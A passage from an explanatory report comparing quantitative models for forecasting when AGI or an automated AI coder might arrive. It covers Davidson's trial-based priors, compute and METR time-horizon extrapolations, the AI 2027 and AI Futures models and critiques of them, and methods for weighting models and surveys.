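| Research, growing 11% a year throughout | 8.0% | 30% |
| Research, growing 11% until 2036 and 4.3% afterwards | 8.0% | 21% |
| Research, with a constant number of researchers after 2036 | 8.0% | 16% |
| Compute, with spending at $1 billion from 2036 | 8.8% | 21% |

On Davidson's assumptions, forecasts using the three units differ by a factor of two for 2036 and nearly agree for 2100. The models with known chances and several goals showed the opposite pattern, agreeing for 2036 and differing by 2100. The near-agreement between units for 2100 depends on the assumed growth in research. If research keeps growing by 11% a year, the chance by 2100 is 30%. If the number of researchers levels off in 2036, the chance is 16%, which is lower than in the calendar-year model.

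Over much longer periods, the end of growth in the number of AI researchers matters most. That number can't grow by 11% a year indefinitely, because researchers would eventually outnumber the population. Once it is constant, the total effort to date grows by a smaller percentage each year. After 10,000 years of work by a constant number of researchers, doubling the total takes roughly another 10,000. The number of trials then rises only with the logarithm of time, and the survival curve falls more slowly than any power of time.

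The next table gives the chance that AGI has still not arrived. The research columns are Davidson's approximate figures for the case where the number of researchers grows until 2100 and then stays constant.

| Years of effort | Calendar years | Research, 4.3% growth to 2100 | Research, 12.9% growth to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 56% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 51% | 32% |
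| 1.2 million | 0.025% | 41% | 28% |

(The last entry for calendar years is 299/(299 + 1,200,000). Davidson's printed table gives a tenth of this, apparently through a slip in its last few rows.)

The first two columns match at 150 years, but after 1.2 million years one is more than 1,600 times the other. Both models have the same first-trial probability, virtual successes and start date, and they give the same forecast for every year up to 2100, so evidence about this century can't distinguish between them. The 41% is also hard to take seriously as a forecast, because it assumes that a constant workforce does research for more than a million years and that no AI systems add to the effective number of researchers.

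### Compute since 2020

Davidson's assumptions imply that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 operations if developers spent $100 million on it, and 6.5 × 10^29 if they spent $100 billion. As of 2026, the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations, already close to the lower figure for 2036.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, and some from better hardware. A run the size of Grok 4 could cost $100 million or less only if computing had become 77 times cheaper since GPT-3. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold over the whole 16 years, so developers have very probably already passed his low spending figure.

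Epoch AI also estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach the central assumption for 2036, a run costing $1 billion, less than two years after Grok 4, and the high assumption about four and a half years after it. These estimates are rough. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that the figures for recent and undisclosed models in a chart based on the same database are uncertain and may change.

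Faster growth has made the trials, and their failures, happen earlier. With the exchange rate of five, the model would have given a 6.7% chance of AGI by the time of a run as large as Grok 4, which is nearly all of the 7% it gave for 2036 under low spending. A forecaster who kept the low-spending assumption would now have almost no trials left before 2036, and would have to put the chance of AGI by then at about 0.2%. That would be absurd after unusually fast growth, so it is reasonable to replace the spending assumption.

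The evolution and log-uniform models both update only on the failure to reach AGI so far, not on what Grok 4 can do, but their forecasts move in opposite directions. In the evolution model, the chance of AGI from the next tenfold increase in compute has fallen from 4.3% after GPT-3 to 3.7% after Grok 4, while in the log-uniform model it has risen from 4.4% to 5.2%.

Counting only the largest run also leaves out other large runs, however much developers learn from them. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, but each would count as a trial only if it set a new compute record. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but found that total harder to measure and forecast.

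### If compute growth slows

Fivefold growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a year by around 2029, with a 90% range from 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than a year appear unlikely, so growth would then slow unless developers added hardware faster. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more on how fast the industry can produce chips and data centres. Capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, so speeding up that production would require dramatic economic changes.

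The models give an estimate of how much such a slowdown would matter. The table assumes that the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations without producing AGI, and it covers the next ten years. The second row leaves out the 1.4-fold growth that comes from longer runs.

| Yearly growth in the largest run | Time to grow tenfold | AGI within ten years, exchange rate of five | AGI within ten years, log-uniform |
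|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 13% | 36% |
| 3.6 times | 1.8 years | 10% | 29% |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6% | 16% |
| No growth | never | 0% | 0% |

Ten years of fivefold annual growth would make the largest training run about ten million times bigger, which is hard to reconcile with the limits on production. The same increase would take nearly 13 years at 3.6 times a year and 23 years at twice a year. In the compute models, slower growth delays every milestone in proportion, so it could make a forecast later by a decade or more without any change in beliefs about how much compute AGI requires.

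The last row shows a weakness of all the compute models. If the largest run stopped growing, they would assign AGI no chance, even though researchers would still be improving algorithms. The calendar-year model is also flawed, because it assigns AGI a 2.6% chance from 2027 to 2036 whether compute grows ten-million-fold or not at all. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in a weighted product of research and compute, as Davidson suggests, could avoid both problems. He left this for future work, partly because it is unclear how to choose the first-trial probability for such a mixture.

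## Models that extrapolate a trend to a capability threshold

Compute measures what developers put into AI systems. A forecaster can instead measure what the systems are able to do, choose a growth law for that quantity, and date the milestone to when the quantity reaches a required level. If the quantity doubles every T months, it grows from a present value Q to a required level L in

T × log₂(L/Q) months.

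Doubling L, or halving Q, delays the date by one doubling time. An error in T changes the whole wait in proportion. To allow for uncertainty, modellers usually draw the inputs at random thousands of times, calculate a date for each draw and report the spread. The biological anchors model works this way, with compute as the measured quantity. More recent threshold models mostly extrapolate the time horizon of AI systems.

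### A worked example with time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a given reliability. METR gives AI systems tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of success rate against length, and finds the length at which the success rate is 50% or 80%. In METR's data as of early 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in the most recent year.

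Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours, a doubling takes four months, and the milestone requires a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which is 6.97 doublings. If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is 28 months.

Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes 10% less, the doublings last 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, and the time for n of them is

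4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

The horizon then reaches one work-year after 21 months. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. In general, the horizon becomes infinite after T/a months, where T is the length of the first doubling in months and a is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last.

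The table shows the wait in months for several required levels.

| Required horizon | Constant doublings | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter | Each 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 year | 28 | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| 10 years | 41 | 33 | 26 | 22 |
| 100 years | 54 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| 1,000 years | 68 | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Infinite | never | 80 | 40 | 27 |

Assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last hardly changes the forecast if the milestone requires a month of work, but it more than halves the wait if the milestone requires a century. With constant doubling times, every tenfold increase in the requirement adds 13 months. With shortening ones, going from one year to ten adds about six months, and going from a hundred years to a thousand adds only three. A forecaster who assumes superexponential growth can therefore be very unsure what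 level is needed and still get a narrow range of dates, entirely because of that assumption.

### The hazard in a threshold model

Suppose the horizon is certain to double every four months, but the required level could be anywhere from a month to a hundred years of work, with equal probability for each doubling in between. The milestone can't arrive in the first 13 months, and from then until month 54 it has an unconditional chance of about 2.4% of arriving in each month. The hazard, which is the chance that it arrives in a given month if it hasn't arrived already, starts at 2.4%, doubles by month 34 and approaches 100% at the end.

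When a model extrapolates a trend to an uncertain threshold, each month without the milestone raises the hazard, because the trend has passed another possible level and fewer remain. Davidson's log-uniform model for compute has a rising hazard for the same reason, but in his calendar-year model each failure lowers the hazard. Two forecasters who use different models but agree about the next few years can therefore draw opposite conclusions if the milestone doesn't arrive in that time.

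Under this forecast, there is also no chance that the capability arrives after month 54. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the trend stalls before reaching the required level, the survival curve falls to 20% by month 54 and stays flat.

The AI Futures Project suggests guessing that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend begins in 2019, so at the end of 2025 this rule supported extrapolating it to the early 2030s. The forecasters write that they would not confidently extend it for thirty years, although some of their simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

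### The models behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Two accompanying models forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that could match a company with 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast.

The simpler model started from an 80% METR time horizon of 15 minutes and extrapolated it with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest to a constant doubling time. The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon required. Eli Lifland's central estimate was ten years of work, while a colleague's was a month and a half.

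Before any further adjustments, these requirements imply waits of 73 and 45 months if the doubling time stays constant, but 37 and 29 months if it shortens. The 80-fold disagreement about the required level therefore changes the date by 28 months in the first case and eight months in the second.

The model then added time for the system to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research. With median inputs, its forecast for the superhuman coder was January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth.

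The forecasters preferred their second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It began with the date when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then extended the time horizon to around half a month of work, a lower threshold than in the first model, and added time for several remaining gaps, such as the ability to handle large and complicated codebases. The central estimates were about 18 months for the horizon stage and about two years for the later gaps. The model therefore combines a threshold model with a sequential one. Its median was December 2028.

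### The objection that the growth law fixed the answer

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique of both models, aimed mainly at the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the requirement. The critic pointed out that even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a requirement of a trillion years, the curve would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

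The critic also argued that METR's series, which then had only 11 points, could not support this choice of curve. The critic fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other reached a few months of work. A broader set of six curves, with plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points, gave dates ranging from within a year to never.

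Even the exponential version grew faster than exponentially in calendar time, because it assumed that AI would speed up research. Extended back in time, this assumption implied that research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated the actual speedup from AI assistance at 3% to 30%.

The second model's description included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but its simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates. However, the dates differed substantially from the curve, so readers could easily have overestimated the influence of the benchmark data.

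The forecasters accepted several of these criticisms but defended superexponential growth. A system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If companies can build such a system with finite compute and research, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes account for more of the difficulty of long tasks than of short ones, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years might therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

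The nanosecond example has a good answer. If doublings get easier as capability rises, a system with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds moves the starting point back by about 36 doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first would then take 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years instead of 45 months.

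This answer removes the absurd result for the starting point but not for the required level. The argument from infinite horizons also concerns where the curve must end up, so it doesn't show that each doubling is 10% rather than 5% easier than the last, or that doublings are already getting easier. The forecasters acknowledged that they were highly uncertain about the curve's form and relied partly on intuitions about coding projects.

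They attributed the poor fit to the past largely to a programming error. The program interpolated total research speed when it should have interpolated only the gain from AI assistance. Research speed was meant to rise from 1.1 times normal at the start to 8.5 times normal with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the program used 3.06 times normal instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting this error alone would have moved the median about nine months later.

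Further corrections, some prompted by another reviewer, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters emphasised that the revised model still gave the scenario a serious chance, but correcting errors that outsiders found within months had moved the median by more than two years.

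### Effective compute and automated research

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both earlier models. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

The model measures capability by effective compute, the amount of training compute that developers would need to match a system's performance using today's methods. Effective compute (E) is actual training compute (C) multiplied by software efficiency (S), so companies can raise it by buying chips or improving their methods.

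The forecasters first project the growth of compute and staff. They then express METR's trend as a function of effective compute and extend it to the required horizon to find how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. As systems approach that amount, the share of coding tasks they take over rises along an S-shaped curve, which the forecasters fit to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

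Automated coding lets researchers run experiments faster, but experiments also use compute, so faster coding has a limited effect. Research effort, R, is the rate of experiments multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. It raises software efficiency according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R,

which has the same form as the equation from Jones that Davidson used. A larger β means that improvements become harder to find more quickly. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which automates more coding and so raises research effort again.

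Under this equation, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up efficiency growth only temporarily. If effort doubles and then resumes its previous growth, efficiency at first improves twice as fast. As the easier improvements run out, efficiency growth returns to its old rate, leaving efficiency 2^(1/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. In the AI 2027 model, doubling research speed would have doubled the growth rate forever, an assumption the forecasters had not noticed.

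With Lifland's median inputs, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year gap between this forecast and the superexponential version's as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly for the horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Smaller speed-up of research before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | about 1 year |
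| Treating compute as an input to experiments | about 1 year |

The forecasters say that improved modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The table supports this less clearly, because the two years for research speed combine the effects of adding diminishing returns, correcting the interpolation error and lowering the estimate of how much intermediate systems help. The old model could have accommodated the lower estimate, but diminishing returns and limits on experiments required new equations.

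### How much the growth law still matters

The new model is far more detailed, but its dates still depend heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, found that switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he kept exponential growth but assumed that the horizon doubled every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the date was 2030.

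In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the model's developers reported a larger change. Starting from the settings on the model's website, the developer made each doubling require 99% as much progress as the one before, which is nearly exponential. The model then forecast the Automated Coder for January 2040. Keeping the original growth law but lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave almost the same date, December 2039.

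The developer could not delay the milestone that far by raising the required horizon, even to the website's maximum. As in the worked example, the required horizon has little influence on the date once doublings shorten quickly. This helps explain how the forecasters could disagree about whether the milestone needs a horizon of a few years or more than a century without their dates differing as much. A commenter thought both levels were far more than necessary to automate most coding.

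Kokotajlo cautions against changing the growth law while keeping the same requirement. He interprets a system's horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a human. An exponential trend never reaches a system that is better than humans at every length, so someone who prefers an exponential needs another interpretation of the horizon, and probably another required level. If that level is lower, a forecaster who assumes slower growth can expect an earlier date. In the worked example, doublings that each take the same time reach a month of work in 14 months, while doublings that each take 10% less time than the last need 30 months to reach a century of work.

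The faster progress since 2024 does not show which law is right. Kokotajlo thought it plausible, but unlikely, that this was the start of a curve heading to infinity. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where he had no reason to expect superexponential growth. Companies had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding successful attempts. They could not keep expanding it at the same rate once it took up most of their training compute. He therefore expected growth to slow towards its long-run average.

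In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Revised inputs and new data moved both medians by about a year and a half within a few months, while the forecasting model stayed essentially the same.

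### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the forecasters wanted alternatives to the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses" in relying on it: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, if any finite one does, and disagreement about superexponential growth leads to vastly different dates.

Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs for a simple version are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

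The required level now matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The present value is much harder to establish:

| Present uplift | Source of the figure | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | autumn 2027 |

METR thought its study was biased downwards, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, but Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Uplift estimates of 1.04 and 4 give dates about two and a half years apart. Using uplift therefore replaces a dispute about a distant capability level with one about how much AI helps now, which better studies could in principle settle.

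The doubling time is uncertain too. In the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the most recent model in the comparison was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months also reflects the judgement of other researchers. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the simple model gives a date of late 2027.

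In the full model, the present uplift and its doubling time determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks. From this, the forecasters find the effective compute at which AI can do all of them. The trend stays close to exponential until the milestone is near, then speeds up. They give this method the most weight, although the time horizon is easier to measure.

Revenue is the other new anchor. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship to the level of revenue they think an Automated Coder would imply. Revenue is easy to observe, but it measures coding ability less directly and also depends on profit margins and on how much compute companies use to serve customers.

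In an earlier, cruder version, the forecast date depends on the choice of revenue threshold as well as the trend. In late 2025 the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It would reach $10 trillion about 20 months earlier, and the trend gives no basis for choosing between the two thresholds.

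All three anchors gave similar dates, but each estimates only the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder, and all three use the same projections of compute, staff and research progress. The forecasters combined the anchors and then used their judgement to adjust the results, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
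|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians lie within about two years of each other, but the 90% dates span forty years. These forecasters use the same model and largely the same evidence, so their disagreement about late dates comes from their inputs and adjustments. In his December 2025 forecast, for example, Lifland had already moved the 90% date from the model's 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown model flaws and shortages of training data. The near-term forecasts also remain unstable. The AI Futures Project revised its dates again in November, less than three months after the August update.

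### Converting a 50% horizon to higher reliability

A capability threshold must specify a success rate as well as a task length. METR's best-known figures are 50% horizons, the task lengths at which systems succeed half the time. Few companies would replace their engineers with a system that fails that often, and the AI Futures Project uses 80% horizons instead. Converting between the two depends on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

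In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. This hazard is separate from the hazard of AGI arriving in a given year, though the mathematics is the same. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), and the 80% horizon is 0.32h.

Other curves give shorter horizons at high reliability. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The slope of 0.8 for METR's type of curve is illustrative, and the Weibull shape of 0.6 is at the low end of the values one analyst fitted to leading models. The last two columns show how long the horizon at the higher reliability would take to reach 16 hours if it doubles every four months.

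| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait for 80% | Wait for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 7 months | 24 months |
| METR's type, slope 0.8 | 2.8 hours | 3 minutes | 10 months | 33 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 11 months | 41 months |

The choice of curve moves the date by about four months at 80% and by more than a year at 99%. The 99% estimates also depend on very short tasks, far from where METR measures the 50% horizon. Even the 80% figure may be less certain than it looks in the table. In a model by another researcher, Moss, tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether one considers a typical task or the average over all tasks. At four months per doubling, a factor of ten moves the date by 13 months.

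By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves can't support this conclusion, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern.

For example, suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, each with a constant hazard, and that the 50% horizon is ten hours for easy tasks and one hour for hard ones. Overall success is 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks, 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. The apparent hazard falls from 28% in the first hour to about 8% an hour between the fourth and the eighth, even though it is constant within every task. The system fails most of the hard tasks early on, so the longer successes come almost entirely from easy ones. Davidson's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI falls for the same reason.

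Zhao proves more generally that, under one standard model of such differences, the same horizon curve is compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, and that no amount of data from single attempts can rule out such a hazard.

Repeated attempts at the same task show how the hazard changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two attempts both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 56% of the time, the same as the success rate for two-hour tasks. Two attempts correspond to a task more than twice as long if the hazard falls within tasks, and less than twice as long if it rises.

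On METR's public data, Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the first version of the data, the results for five leading models suggest a rising hazard. In the second version, the results depend on how METR obtained the human times. These findings assume that attempts are independent and that a long task resembles a short one continued for longer, which the data can't confirm. The apparent rise could also mean that human time only loosely measures a task's difficulty for AI.

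The distinction affects how much a company can gain by letting a system try again, even though the horizon curve from single attempts is the same in both cases. Suppose the company allows five attempts at each four-hour task and can recognise a correct result. If every task has the same 41% chance of success per attempt, the system completes 93% of them. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, it completes 64%, because five attempts are rarely enough for the hard ones.

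## Weighting several models and fitting curves to expert answers

A forecaster who finds several models plausible usually weights each one by the probability that it is the right one and averages their forecasts. The weights should change over time, because each year without AGI is stronger evidence against some models than others.

### How failures change the weights

Davidson combines versions of his own model this way. He sets the weights as they might have looked in 1956, then updates them on the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. Suppose model i starts with weight wᵢ and gives a chance Sᵢ of no AGI by then. By Bayes' rule,

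new weight of model i = wᵢSᵢ / (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + …).

A model that made AGI by 2020 very likely therefore loses most of its weight to models that made it unlikely.

In one of Davidson's cases, three calendar-year models start with equal weights. Each has one virtual success, and they differ only in the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 1956 | Weight at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
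|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 33.3% | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 33.3% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 33.3% | 56.3% | 1.5% |

The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is

0.074 × 18.0% + 0.364 × 8.9% + 0.563 × 1.5% = 5.4%.

If each model kept a weight of one third, the estimated chance would be 9.5%. That calculation uses the 64 failures to lower each model's estimate but not to update the models' weights. The gap between the results with fixed and updated weights grows with the horizon. By 2100, the chance is 20% with updated weights and 31% with fixed ones.

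The update is correct only if the weights don't already reflect the failures. Someone who picks weights today, knowing that AGI has not arrived, and then updates them on the years since 1956 counts the same evidence twice.

If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2100, the model that started at 1/1000 will have 65% of the weight, and after 10,000 years it will have 89%. It gains weight because it always gives the highest chance to another year without AGI. Its weight never approaches 100%, because the three survival curves have the same kind of heavy tail. After a large number of years T, the curves are close to 9/T, 99/T and 999/T, so the weights settle near 1%, 9% and 90%. If the yearly chances were known to be 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the tails would be exponential, and the 1/1000 model would have 99.99% of the weight after 1,000 years.

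The near and distant parts of an averaged forecast can therefore come from different models. In this example, the two models with earlier forecasts contribute 85% of the probability of AGI by 2036, while the model with the latest forecast contributes nearly all the probability on dates thousands of years away.

### The possibility that AGI never arrives

A forecaster can also include a model in which AGI is impossible. This model assigns a probability of 100% to every failure to develop AGI, so its weight can only increase until AGI arrives. The table adds this model to Davidson's central calendar-year model.

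| Initial weight on "impossible" | Weight at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 18% | 2383 |
| 10% | 12% | 3.7% | 16% | about 2500 |
| 20% | 23% | 3.2% | 14% | about 2700 |

Even a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible lowers the forecast for 2036 by only one percentage point, but it makes the median three centuries later. With an initial weight of 10%, the survival curve levels off at 10% instead of falling towards zero, and after about 2,400 years of failure the forecaster would think AGI is more likely to be impossible than possible.

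It is hard to distinguish between AGI being impossible and AGI being extremely hard using evidence from this century. A model with a first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives only a 2.5% chance of AGI by 2100, so a few more decades of failure would barely shift weight from that model to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible.

### Davidson's combined estimates

Davidson's overall forecast combines the three definitions of a trial with some weight on AGI being impossible. He gives a central version and two more extreme ones.

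| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 1956 (the rest is on 2000) | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
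| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson acknowledges that he chose the weights by intuition. In the central version, updating them on the failure to develop AGI by 2020 has little effect. Applying the initial weights to his central forecasts of 4%, 8% and 15% gives 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or 8.1%. None of these models had made AGI by 2020 very likely, so the failure to develop it by then is only weak evidence for one model over another. The small weight on a later start date also offsets some of the change.

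The range from 1% to 18% shows how far the forecast moves when the main inputs all change in the same direction. It isn't an interval with a stated chance of containing the right answer.

The central figures also imply a 13% chance of AGI between 2037 and 2100 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036. The hazard averages about 0.5% a year up to 2036 and 0.2% a year afterwards. Much of the fall comes from Davidson's assumption that research and compute will grow more slowly after 2036.

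### Epoch AI's review of models

Davidson's combination stays within one framework. In its 2023 review, Epoch AI compared quite different frameworks, and eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

The review divides the models into "inside-view" models, which use detailed evidence about the technology, such as trends in computing, and "outside-view" models, which use reference classes and broad historical rates. The outside-view group includes Davidson's model, the model that forecasts the next great change in economic production, and a model based on insights. The insight-based model starts from a guess about what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, then assumes that the rest will arrive at the steady rate its builders found in the record since 1945.

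| Model | View | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | inside | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |
| Whole brain emulation | inside | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 3% |
| Davidson's model | outside | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 28% |
| Change in economic production | outside | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 16% |
| Insights | outside | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 3% |
| Weighted average | | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

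The inside-view models have medians in the 2050s and 2060s, while the outside-view medians all fall after 2100. The combined median is 2089, which is not close to any single model's median.

The combined forecast also depends on whose weights one uses. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. Applied to the figures in the table, the first person's weights imply a 41% chance by 2050 and 69% by 2100, while the second's imply 16% and 33%. The choice between kinds of model therefore makes more difference here than adding goals did in Davidson's matched comparison, where the chance by 2100 ranged from 18% to 30%.

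If the milestones hadn't arrived by 2050, the weight on biological anchors would fall from 50% to 37%, and the combined weight on the three outside-view models would rise from 47% to 60%. The chance of arrival by 2100 would then be 31%, compared with 37% if the weights stayed fixed. The calculation is only illustrative, because the models don't all forecast the same milestone.

The review also covers five forecasts that rest on judgement instead of an explicit model. Their medians were 2039 for the forecasting site Metaculus, 2040 for Ajeya Cotra's personal view, 2043 for the forecasting team Samotsvety, 2059 for a 2022 survey of AI researchers and 2060 for Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI thinks most of these forecasters relied on an inside view of recent progress.

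It took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, because each model gives the chance of AGI under its own assumptions and the weights are the chances that those assumptions hold. For people's overall judgements, it instead took a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which responds much more to extreme views. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%.

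### Which of these forecasts events have overtaken

The 2022 survey is the most clearly outdated, because later rounds have replaced its median of 2059 with earlier dates. The biological anchors median of 2052 was already out of date in the review, which included Cotra's updated personal forecast, derived from the same model, with a median of 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of both compute-based models and prediction markets are now in the 2030s. The brain emulation model had lost credibility by 2023, partly because its projections of computing power had not come true.

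The outside-view models can't become outdated in the same way, because they mostly don't take AI progress into account. The exception is Davidson's compute version, since training runs have grown much faster than he assumed. Samotsvety and Metaculus had each given a 10% chance of AGI by 2024 or 2025. Those years have passed without it, but this counts only slightly against them, since a 10% chance already meant that AGI was unlikely by then.

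### Fitting a curve to three answers

Forecasts based on expert surveys also depend on model structure, which enters when someone fits a curve to the respondents' numbers.

AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in AI, runs the longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers, which began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. The survey includes questions about two milestones. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

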